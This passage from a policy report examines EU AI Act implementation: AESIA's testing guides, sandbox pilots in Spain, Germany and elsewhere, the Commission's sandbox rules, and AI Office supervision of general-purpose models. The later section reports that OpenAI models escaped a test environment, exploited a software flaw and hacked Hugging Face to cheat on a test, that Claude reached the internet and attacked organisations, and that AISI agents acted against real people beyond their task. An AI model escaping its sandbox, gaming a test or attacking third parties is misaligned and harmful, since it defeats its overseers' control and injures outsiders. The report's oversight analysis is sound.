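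The examples in guide 6 do not quite match those in the other guides. The public aid system decides by itself in the guide on technical documentation, while in guide 6 an official has to approve each amount. The insulin pump delivers doses automatically in one place and waits for a doctor in another. AESIA generally recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, because harm may be difficult to reverse. But a pump that waits for a doctor before each dose needs different tests from one that reacts within minutes.

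### Systems built on language models

The guides are weakest on large language models, which write and answer questions in ordinary language. Guide 9 dates from December 2025, but its baselines for the state of the art are BERT and the first three versions of GPT, the newest of which appeared in 2020. AESIA warns that such lists need updating. An older model can still provide an inexpensive comparison for a system that sorts texts, but its performance is a poor guide to what a good system can do today.

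The metrics are about as old. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, and AESIA has the complaints system's provider report it as a measure of accuracy. It measures whether the model is familiar with the language of complaints, but not whether it can tell false complaints from genuine ones. BLEU, developed for machine translation, counts the sequences of words that a text shares with a reference text. A text can therefore score well even if it gives the opposite, unsafe instruction, since "Open the valve before the pressure drops" and "Do not open the valve before the pressure drops" share almost all their words.

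At least one participant in the pilot, Airbus with its Gemini-based assistant for operators, needed better tools than these. A useful test might give the assistant 200 questions, including some that its instruction document does not answer, and have experienced operators mark each reply as right, wrong or a proper refusal. The testers would ask each question several times and in different words, because a language model's answers can vary. They could also hide a false instruction in the document to see whether the assistant follows it. Guides 9 and 10 describe no such procedure.

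In the Spanish guides, AESIA recommends TextAttack, a tool for altering texts to mislead a model, and wants providers to update their robustness results after every relevant change to the model. These updates matter a great deal for a company that builds on someone else's model, since the supplier may replace it. But AESIA mostly assumes that the provider trained the model itself. For example, the model card is supposed to list the number of parameters, which the suppliers of many commercial models do not disclose. The EDPS considers it especially important to identify and reduce risks when a system has a complicated supply chain with many companies. The Spanish guides needed a worked example of such a system, and the pilot could have provided one.

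### One set of methods for many sectors and small firms

AESIA can reasonably defend leaving so much open, because no single error limit would suit systems as different as its five examples. It warns in guide 9 that its examples illustrate a way of reaching a technical conclusion and are not general solutions. AESIA (2025) also listed among the work's aims reducing the regulatory burden, especially for small firms and start-ups, and a long list of compulsory tests would have increased that burden.

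The Brussels think tank CERRE accepts much of this argument. Its *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) says that criteria both general and useful are inherently difficult to find because techniques and uses vary so much. But it proposes a general principle for determining how accurate a system should be, with more detailed guidance for particular areas of risk. This would be a middle way between one limit for everybody and none at all. A guide could, for instance, require every provider to compare its system's errors with those of the people or older system it replaces, and let each sector set the resulting figure.

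The argument about small firms counts partly against the guides. Guide 10 covers methods from simple averages to theorem-proving software, as well as backup data centres in different locations, and recommends a branch of game theory for managing cultural change in the company. AESIA makes some allowance for size, such as letting a small firm use a working group instead of an evaluation committee, but it rarely indicates which tests matter most. A large company has statisticians who can choose among 50 metrics, but a start-up with six employees may well use the one in the example, which for the complaints system is the area under the ROC curve.

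A short common core of measures for any system that sorts cases into categories would have helped such a firm more. The provider would report the confusion matrix for the mix of cases it expects in real use, the score of a system that always gives the most common answer, the error rates for each group and the uncertainty of every figure. It would write down its thresholds before running the test, as Article 9 already requires. Nearly all of this is somewhere in guide 9, and the figures take little time to calculate once the test data exist.

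Good test data are much harder for a small firm to get. A start-up that wants to sell software to the police cannot easily collect thousands of reliably investigated complaints. For fairness testing, AESIA points providers to public datasets such as the COMPAS records, but those records cover American defendants and reveal little about how a system would treat complaints in Seville. A ministry or a police force could assemble a suitable dataset, keep part of it secret so that nobody can train on it, and let every provider test on the same cases.

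## Trials in other member states and common rules for sandboxes, 2024 to 2026

Two German start-ups ran into this shortage of test data in 2025. Both were developing medical products with AI and had agreed to take part in a simulated AI Act sandbox. Neither had data it could lawfully use for testing, so nobody tested the products. The simulation mainly tried out the sandbox procedure: whom to admit, what to offer them and which authority should answer which question.

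### Germany's simulated sandbox

The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates Germany's energy and telecoms networks, started the pilot in May 2025 with the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. A draft federal law of September 2025 would make the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for AI Act sandboxes, so the pilot gave the agency practice for a role it expected to take on. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's final report, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), the project lasted seven months and companies took part for about five.

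Officials drew up a schedule for each company in place of the sandbox plan that the Act requires. They met regularly to compare experiences, talked to people who knew other sandboxes, and brought in specialists from research, professional associations and other authorities. Each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

The Centre Responsible Digitality (ZEVEDI), a network of Hessian universities, advised the project and prepared the final report. ZEVEDI receives support from the Hessian ministry that helped run the pilot, so the report was not an independent evaluation.

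### One product under three laws

The final report discusses the two products only together. It identifies the overlap between the AI Act, the EU's Medical Device Regulation and the GDPR as the central problem. The overlap would arise, for example, if a start-up developed an app that examines photographs of moles and advises a doctor which ones to remove.

The start-up must first find out whether its app is high-risk. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs assessment by a notified body, and this requirement makes the app high-risk under the AI Act. If the start-up removed the advice so that the app only stored photographs, the app would probably avoid both the assessment and the high-risk classification.

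The Bundesnetzagentur expects sandboxes to help companies with such choices, including restructuring a project to aim for a different risk category. This is useful when a company removes a dangerous function. But a company might just rewrite the app's stated purpose while doctors keep using it to decide which moles to remove. To tell the difference, officials would have to look at how people will actually use the product.

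The start-up next needs test images. The AI Act requires these to represent the app's future patients, with enough examples of darker skin and of rare cancers. Hospitals have such images, but they are health data collected to treat people, so the start-up needs a legal basis under the GDPR to use them for another purpose. Asking the patients of one clinic for consent would be lawful, but it might yield only 500 photographs, mostly of pale skin.

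In a real sandbox, Article 59 of the AI Act lets participants reuse personal data, under strict conditions, to develop certain systems in the public interest, including systems for detecting disease. The German simulation had no legal status as a sandbox, so its two companies presumably could not rely on this article.

Finally, the start-up has to show that the app works. The medical device rules require a clinical evaluation, and the AI Act requires accuracy figures, including for particular groups. If the start-up planned early, one study could meet both requirements. It could, for instance, compare the app's advice with laboratory results for several hundred moles and report the errors by skin type. A company that discovered the second set of requirements after finishing its study might have to repeat the study.

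The pilot's roadmap deals with this kind of planning. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026), it shows how the AI Act and the medical device rules work together during development. Bundesnetzagentur's website also describes a separate document from the two cases that sets out the high-risk requirements for medical devices with AI. The two documents are probably the pilot's most useful products for other companies, since many medical start-ups face the same two laws. They explain what a company has to prove, although no company in the cases they draw on reached the stage of proving it.

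### Whom to admit, and when

The German authorities want sandboxes to be selective. A company should bring a legal question that matters to many others, that seriously holds back innovation, and that it could not settle by asking a lawyer. Bundesnetzagentur refers companies that only want general advice to other services, such as the economics ministry's innovation portal.

The product also has to be far enough along for the company to bring planning documents, technical documentation and testable software, but still open to design changes. Officials should check before admission whether suitable test data exist. Both of the pilot's cases would have had a problem with this check, and the authorities' advice is credible partly because they had seen what happens without such data.

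Spain had required products to be at least working prototypes, which made testing possible but left less room to change the design. The German authorities suggest admitting products at different stages for different purposes. An early project might get a legal feasibility study, and a nearly finished one might get a final technical check. This would suit the mole app, whose developer needs to know about the data rules long before there is anything to test. But a product that went through both stages would take up officials' time twice.

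The pilot also showed that companies often expect more than guidance from a sandbox. A sandbox does not provide legal counsel, and Bundesnetzagentur advises authorities to make this clear at the start. The companies were particularly concerned about confidentiality. The authorities recommend agreeing on precise confidentiality terms in advance, in writing if necessary, and attaching a publishable summary to each exit report.

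Such a summary would be a compromise between Norway's full reports and Spain's permanent confidentiality. What outsiders learn would depend on what the company lets the authority include. A summary that explained which groups of patients were missing from the test data, and how the company discovered the gap, would be much more useful than one that said only that the company had improved its data.

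### Questions the pilot left open

Officials who have studied one company's product may later advise its competitor. Suppose the mole app's developer has found a way to collect images lawfully, and a rival enters the sandbox a year later with the same problem. Officials who share the method give away the first company's work, but if they withhold it, the rival gets worse advice than they could give. The Bundesnetzagentur raises this problem but has no solution yet.

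The authorities also could not say how lessons would reach the people who write the rules. In Germany, state bodies often police products, while the rules are made at federal and EU level. The AI Act provides several channels for feedback, but the authorities thought it too early to judge how well they would work.

They were more confident about sandboxes in general, concluding from the pilot that sandboxes are effective if authorities choose cases carefully and run the work as a structured learning process. Two early products are not enough evidence for this, because nobody knows whether either will pass a conformity assessment, or whether its developer would have done as well with a good consultant. The pilot's practical advice on admission, confidentiality and test data is better supported, because it came from difficulties the officials faced themselves.

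### Sweden, the Netherlands and EUSAiR

Swedish public bodies also tested sandboxes. Cullen International (2024) reported that Sweden's data protection authority was going to join a pilot sandbox to prepare the public sector for the AI Act. eSam, through which Swedish public agencies cooperate on digital matters, ran a pilot to contribute knowledge about sandboxes under the Act. Its final report, *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2026), covers legal matters and the working method, and has a matrix of questions as an annex. The matrix could help another authority more than a description of the pilot would, because its officials could go through the same questions with their own participants.

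Denmark also planned a sandbox in 2024, but Cullen International describes it as offering expertise on the GDPR. That makes it more like the Norwegian and French sandboxes than a trial of the AI Act.

The Dutch authorities began by designing their sandbox. RDI's *Documenten*, a list of publications by the Netherlands' digital infrastructure inspectorate, includes a proposal for it dated 25 March 2025. The proposal set out how several supervisory authorities would cooperate. In July 2025 the data protection authority said the definitive sandbox would start by August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules*. The Digital Omnibus later gave all member states another year to set up a sandbox.

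EUSAiR, an EU-funded project on AI sandboxes, opened pilots to participants from across Europe. Companies could bring any system that raised a meaningful regulatory question, such as whether it was high-risk or how the AI Act fitted with the GDPR. The European Commission also invited research institutions, publicly funded testing centres and national authorities that wanted to improve their own sandboxes. The Bundesnetzagentur took part. The EUSAiR pilots could correct a weakness of the national ones, in which officials mostly saw only their own methods.

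*The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) builds on EUSAiR's idea of sandboxes "à la carte", in which participants get the services their project needs. It proposes software with a shared library of tests. An official or company would choose the tests that suit a product, and the software would set up a test environment and a dashboard to track the results. Outside developers could add their own tests, some for a fee.

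For the mole app, a German official might choose a test that compares the rate of missed cancers across skin types. A Spanish official could later run the same test on a rival app and compare the results. None of the national pilots produced evidence that other authorities could compare in this way. However, someone would still have to decide which tests are good enough for the library, because a larger library would not help an official who cannot tell good tests from misleading ones. The Spanish guides already list dozens of measures, and the example in them uses a misleading one.

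### Where the trials agree and disagree

The three best-documented programmes differed in what they admitted and how long they took:

| | Norway's data protection sandbox | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the products | Mostly early | Working prototype or already on sale | Early |
| Length | 3 to 6 months per project | About 14 months for 12 systems | About 5 months for 2 products |
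| Interest from applicants | 63 applications for 13 places in four rounds | 41 or 44 applications for up to 12 places | Two companies agreed to take part |
| Technical testing | Little, and no test platform | By participants, results not published | None |

Companies were repeatedly unsure whether their systems were high-risk. Nine of Spain's rejected applications failed on this point, and the German authorities put help with classification first among a sandbox's services. Many classification questions probably don't need a sandbox. A company whose system sorts CVs can find its answer in Annex III, and a helpdesk official could provide it in an afternoon. Sandboxes would be better used for hard cases, such as a wellness app whose users treat its advice as a diagnosis.

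Finding the right authority was another common difficulty. The mole app's developer may have to deal with a notified body, a medical device authority, a data protection authority and the AI Act's market surveillance authority. The companies in the German pilot benefited in practice from learning who was responsible for what. Bundesnetzagentur therefore describes an up-to-date overview of authorities and experts as a sandbox's core resource. A start-up would find it hard to put together such an overview on its own.

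The same authorities consider technical AI expertise essential, as Norway's experience had already suggested. But the German pilot revealed little about whether they had enough of it, because officials can discuss representative data without knowing how to test such data, and the pilot had no product for them to test.

Interest from companies is harder to judge. Spain and Norway had more applicants than places. The German authorities expect a sandbox will eventually have to turn companies away, but they also advise it to advertise in its first years and encourage suitable companies to apply. Both may be right, since many companies like free advice but fewer have the kind of legal question Germany wants. The number of applications is therefore a weak measure of how useful a sandbox would be.

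Time may limit sandboxes more than demand does. An authority that took two products at a time for five months each would handle fewer than five a year, even without technical tests. At that pace, most companies with high-risk systems would never enter a sandbox and could benefit only from what the authorities publish about the few that do. The German final report doesn't give the staff hours or costs, which other authorities would need to plan.

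### The Commission's common rules

The AI Act left the detailed arrangements for sandboxes to the Commission, which published draft rules on 2 December 2025 and adopted them on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site about EU law, reproduces the recitals of the resulting Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, which give the Commission's reasons. The rules apply to all AI Act sandboxes, including joint, regional and sectoral ones and any that the EDPS sets up for the EU's own institutions.

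When choosing participants, authorities consider a project's regulatory or practical difficulty, public benefit, maturity and degree of innovation. They also consider how much they would learn about the sector and whether those lessons could help others, which Spain's scoring did not cover. A new way of complying with the law or protecting fundamental rights can also count as innovative, so a company with an ordinary credit-scoring model could be a good candidate if it had found a better way to detect discrimination. Rejected applicants have a right to appeal.

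Public bodies now get free access on the same terms as small firms. Authorities may charge larger companies the actual cost of the services. This matters for what regulators learn because the German authorities thought some lessons might require projects from larger, experienced companies.

The draft also required the sandbox plan to include safeguards against risks during testing, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. The Commission adds in the final recitals that the plan should address the participant's needs and the support it will receive. A good plan for the mole app would state how many images of each skin type the developer needs and what error rate would require it to redesign the app. If the plan said only that the developer would "assess accuracy", the authority would have little to hold the developer to.

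The Commission encourages authorities to provide a test environment or refer participants to one, such as the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities. It also wants notified bodies involved where appropriate, as long as this does not compromise their duties as assessors. This would have helped in Germany, where a notified body could have explained what evidence it would later accept. However, an assessor who has helped shape a product may find it harder to reject.

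The new rules specify the contents of the exit report that the authority writes at the end of a project. The Commission wants authorities elsewhere to learn from the reports' key findings. An authority that publishes a report must use an official EU language, preferably one that many companies in other countries understand. But the AI Act still requires the company's consent before publication, so the new rules may make exit reports easier to compare without making many of them public.

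Annual reports could fill part of this gap. Article 57 of the AI Act requires authorities to report each year to the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board on their sandboxes' progress and results, including incidents, lessons and any recommendations for revising the Act. They must publish the reports or summaries online. The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that waits until the deadline of 2 August 2027 to open one would not have to report until August 2028. By then, the high-risk rules for recruitment and credit scoring would have applied for eight months.

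The Commission also expects authorities to use common templates from the Board and to change them only where strictly necessary. This conflicts somewhat with the German advice, which favours comparable procedures but warns against uniform workflows and calls for a "routine of flexibility". The two approaches can probably coexist if the templates specify what authorities report but not how they work. For example, a template could require every exit report to state which tests the company ran and their results, without prescribing the tests. The Board may update the templates based on experience.

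### The Council recommendation

The Commission proposed wider principles for regulatory sandboxes on 9 September 2026, together with a European Innovation Act. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December that the member states had agreed on these principles, based on a statement by the Council, in which their governments sit.

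The recommendation is not binding, and its direct effect on AI Act sandboxes is probably small. The Commission aimed its proposal at areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, as Europalov reports, whereas AI Act sandboxes have their own rules. The recommendation also allows for temporary exemptions from legal requirements, which the AI Act does not explicitly offer. A company testing delivery robots might therefore need one sandbox under the AI Act for the robot's software and a separate national one for an exemption from traffic rules.

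The Council asks member states to set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable for damage, how to protect intellectual property and confidential information, and how a product reaches the market after the test. It encourages agreements that settle which authority is responsible for what in cross-border sandboxes. Member states should also have procedures for stopping an experiment that fails or could cause harm.

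The recommendation includes guidance for governments and the Commission on collecting and analysing results, encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes, and promotes the exchange of good practices. This addresses a weakness of the AI trials, since Norway's evaluators had no comparison group and Germany's pilot ended before anyone could know whether its advice had worked. Under good guidance, authorities would record a product's error rates before and after the sandbox, count the hours both sides spent, and contact the company again a year later. None of this would be expensive, but authorities have to start at the beginning of a project because they cannot reconstruct the first error rates afterwards.

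The Commission's rules for AI sandboxes also call for the Commission and the Board to evaluate the sandboxes' effects and how authorities run them. The rules allow an independent body to do this work but don't require it, so the first evaluation could again come from the organisations that set up the sandboxes.

### Whether lessons will travel

Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, is optimistic about the proposed Council recommendation. He sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below that could help build a shared European innovation culture. On this view, even a non-binding text matters, because officials who describe their experiments in the same way can learn from one another and notice which rules cause trouble in several countries. If authorities in Germany, Spain and Sweden all reported that companies could not lawfully obtain test data, the Commission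 would find that harder to dismiss than a complaint from one start-up.

Others expect national differences to persist. Deirdre Ahern, in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies three challenges for member states: building capacity, coordinating their work and making sandboxes attractive to companies. The European Parliamentary Research Service also notes that capacity is uneven and that companies may choose lenient sandboxes. The AI Act could add to this problem because a sandbox has the same legal effect throughout the EU. A company could therefore go to the least demanding authority and take its exit report to an assessor in another member state.

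The sceptics have the stronger case on technical testing. Common rules can settle fees, forms and admission criteria quite quickly, but they cannot provide a small authority with staff who know how to test a medical algorithm. A shared template might hide differences in expertise between authorities, since two exit reports with the same headings could rest on very different work. The optimists are more convincing on legal questions. Once German officials have worked out how the AI Act and the medical device rules fit together, their Danish colleagues can read the answer without hiring more staff.

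The Commission and the Board could measure how far practice differs by giving several member states' authorities the same technical file, with a few deliberate faults, and comparing what each one finds. If the German officials noticed that the mole app had hardly any test images of dark skin and another country's officials missed this, the second authority would know what to learn, and assessors would know how much weight to give its exit reports.

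## Supervision of general-purpose AI models, August 2025 to December 2026

Companies that train general-purpose AI models had legal duties from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Its powers to investigate and to order changes also began only on that date, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Until then, the Commission's AI Office could ask a company questions but could not make it answer.

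### What the law and the Code of Practice ask for

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

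As with high-risk systems, the Act says little about how to do any of this, and there are no harmonised standards for models yet. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills the gap for now. It has a chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. Apart from the copyright policy, the Code asks for four main documents:

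| Document | What the provider writes | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation form | The model's design and size, its training data, and the computing power and energy used | On request |
| Safety and security framework | How the company will test for systemic risks, which results call for which safeguards, and who is responsible | Within five working days of the company confirming it |
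| Model report | What the model can do, how the company tested it, and why the company considers it safe enough to release | Normally by the time of release |
| Serious incident report | What happened, what harm it did and how the company responded | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In its framework, a company might define one tier for models that help a skilled hacker work faster, and a higher tier for models that can break into a well-defended network alone. It also sets out which safeguards each tier requires and how much risk it will accept. Before release, the company tests the model, works out which tier it has reached, and explains in the model report why the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Code, outside evaluators should also test the model in most cases. But the company defines the tiers itself, much as providers choose their own minimum scores under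 the Spanish guides.

The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, though signing does not bring a presumption of conformity. Companies that have not signed have the same duties but must show compliance another way.

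### A year of voluntary cooperation

During the first year, the AI Office depended on what companies were willing to tell it. It had promised not to treat gaps in implementing the Code as broken commitments if signatories were working towards it in good faith. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the Office's approach in this period "very cooperative". Mätzler's law firm represents model providers in the EU, so this is a view from the companies' side.

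Outsiders cannot tell how many frameworks and model reports the AI Office received in that year, or how good they were. The duty to publish a summary of training data is easier to check because the results are public, and cooperation there did not work well. Many companies had provided only brief information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and some had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright. Their confidential safety documents were not necessarily as thin. A detailed list of training data could help a copyright holder to sue, so companies have a reason to be vague about it that does not apply to safety tests.

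The most serious event of the year to August 2026 came in July. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did this to cheat on the test they were taking (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

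Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, but Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both may be right, since OpenAI could have notified the AI Office after publishing the post, or without members of parliament hearing about it. If OpenAI did notify the AI Office, at least one of the Code's four documents has been used in a real emergency.

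### The first four months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained its full powers. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office.

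The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety. The AI Office asked how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and faces a fine if it still does not answer.

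The fact that the AI Office had to ask about these matters suggests that a year of dialogue had not given it a clear picture of them, at least for some providers. Virkkunen said that the safety questions did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some, so the cooperative year may have worked with some companies and not with others. The AI Office may also have wanted formal answers because they are more useful than informal ones if it later wants to impose a fine.

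After the summer's incidents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers on 11 September to get their models under control and pointed out that the Commission could recall them (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of the article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. It is not entirely clear whether the AI Office had made new requests, because the topics that Virkkunen listed in October closely match those from August.

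By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays the questions from the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The questions are sensible, but two of them concern basic facts that a good incident report would have included months earlier.

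*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. The exemption would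 also be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship, but Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU.

If the exemption applies, the AI Office can examine a model once a company sells it but has little authority over tests done before then. Both companies' models attacked outsiders during such tests.

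### Too slow and too small?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his comment and a New York Times article that described the Act as a cautionary tale. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained in July that Europe had responded with silence to the first autonomous intrusion on record.

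Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups published an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Touzet wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, because only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

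A Commission official, also speaking to Soares, replied that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The official said the Office would keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. In September, Regnier responded to the charge of inaction by saying the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper.

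The criticism of staffing seems stronger than the criticism of speed. The first requests went out three weeks after the powers began, and it would have been hard to open a well-founded investigation much sooner. But the compliance and safety teams together have 72 people, and would have 110 even if they received all the new posts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its figure is not neutral. Still, the 72 people have to supervise several of the world's richest technology companies, dozens of smaller model providers, and the AI products that the Omnibus moved to Brussels.

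The Commission also faces pressure from the United States not to fine American companies. After it announced a fine of 890 million euros against Google under a different law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies. That makes it riskier to fine an American AI company on the basis of a disputed exemption.

### No documented sandbox took in a model

Officials running the sandboxes gained almost no direct experience with general-purpose models, so the sandboxes offer little help to an understaffed regulator supervising them. Spain's only call for applications left these models out, although the country's decree would have allowed them, and the Spanish guides cover them in little more than a few definitions. The documented projects in Norway, France and Germany dealt with particular systems or uses of data.

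The closest cases were the Norwegian university's trial of Microsoft's Copilot and Airbus's Gemini-based assistant in Spain. Both used models that outside companies had trained. The university and Airbus could see how the models behaved with their own documents, but presumably had no access to the models' training or safety tests.

The sandbox that the AI Office may now open is also limited to AI systems, but it could help officials learn about the underlying models. If Mistral brought an assistant built on its own model, for example, the AI Office would examine the assistant, but the people who trained the model would be present and could explain why it behaves as it does. No national sandbox has had that advantage. The AI Office's sandbox would also be useful for studying agents, which act on a user's behalf and are closer than chatbots to the systems that caused trouble in July.

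### What could carry over

The AI Office could easily turn the Code into a checklist like the Spanish one to find gaps in providers' compliance. Mätzler infers from the August requests that the Office expects providers to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. A checklist suits these questions. It would probably expose many gaps among the 30 or more companies that received copyright questions, but fewer at OpenAI or Anthropic, which have enough staff to fill in every row.

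*Document review.* Suppose a company states in its model report that its new model cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help. Someone who had reviewed files in the Spanish sandbox would know to check that the company ran the test before release, on the version it is selling, and against the limit in its own framework. These checks are useful and require no knowledge of hacking. But the reviewer would not know whether the testers gave the model enough time, the right tools and a realistic target, and a failure on any of these could make a dangerous model look harmless.

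Reviewing documents can be effective when the reviewer knows the subject. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks of its own models. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version as a result. Similarly, companies in the sandboxes revised their documents after discussing them with officials, but METR's reviewers had years of experience testing such models.

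What officials learned about quality management in the sandboxes may be useful here, because the summer's incidents were partly failures of ordinary procedure. Somebody gave an agent a route to the internet, or failed to notice that it had one, and nobody stopped the agent in time. A sandbox official would ask who approves a test, who watches it, who can halt it and where the company records all this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to answer the same questions after an incident of its own. But officials mainly learned from the sandboxes how to check that such procedures exist on paper.

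There is no public evidence that any participant in the Spanish pilot reported a real incident. The guide's basic approach would also suit model providers, who would report the number of events, their dates, the versions involved, the people affected and the countries. The Commission was still asking for some of this information in November.

Deciding what to report is harder. A fatal dose from an insulin pump is clearly an incident, but a lab that runs thousands of tests will often see a model try something it should not, and most attempts fail. The AI Office could not read reports of every attempt, but if the lab reported only successful attacks, the Office could not learn from the near misses that came before them.

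Officials in Spain, Norway and Germany learned to question engineers, classify products and work with other authorities. These skills are useful in Brussels, but most of the people who have them work elsewhere. They can share what they know through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, whose members exchanged experiences with sandboxes at their meeting on 18 November 2026, as Uuk reports. People learn much less from an exchange at a meeting than they would from working together for a year.

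The sandboxes could also give the AI Office evidence, hard to get otherwise, about whether model providers' documentation is usable. Providers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. A national official who helps such a company with its risk analysis will quickly notice if the documents are too vague to use. The company could then complain to the AI Office through its dedicated channel for such firms. The European Commission asks complainants for reasons and supporting evidence, and a sandbox project would be a good source of both. Airbus's work with Gemini could have tested this, but the Spanish authorities have published nothing about it.

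### What the trials did not prepare anyone for

The tests in the Spanish guides are based on a system's intended purpose. A provider of software that assesses complaints to the police can collect complaints, count the software's errors on them and decide whether there are too many. A general-purpose model has no single purpose that determines which cases to test. The same model might write school essays and look for flaws in a bank's software, and its error rate on essays doesn't measure how well it finds those flaws.

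For systemic risks, the evaluator also usually wants to prove that a model cannot or would not do something dangerous. A failed attempt is weak evidence of this, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool. The sandboxes gave officials no practice in proving this. Start-ups want to show that their products work, so officials are used to checking for exaggerated abilities, but with a dangerous ability they have to check that the company has not underestimated it.

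Most sandbox participants were small firms or public bodies that received free advice and often knew less about the law than the officials did. The leading AI companies, by contrast, employ many of the people who invented the tests, and they decide what outsiders can see. Officials who learned to help start-ups complete their files have had little practice in challenging confident experts.

Testing for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run,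 and rethought how it designs them. Several of its teams worked on this with the UK's national cybersecurity agency, and AISI had resumed most of its tests by 1 October. If a specialised institute had such difficulty, the AI Office would need considerable preparation before using its power to evaluate models in this way. None of the sandboxes had a test environment built for tests like these.

### What reviewing the evidence has required

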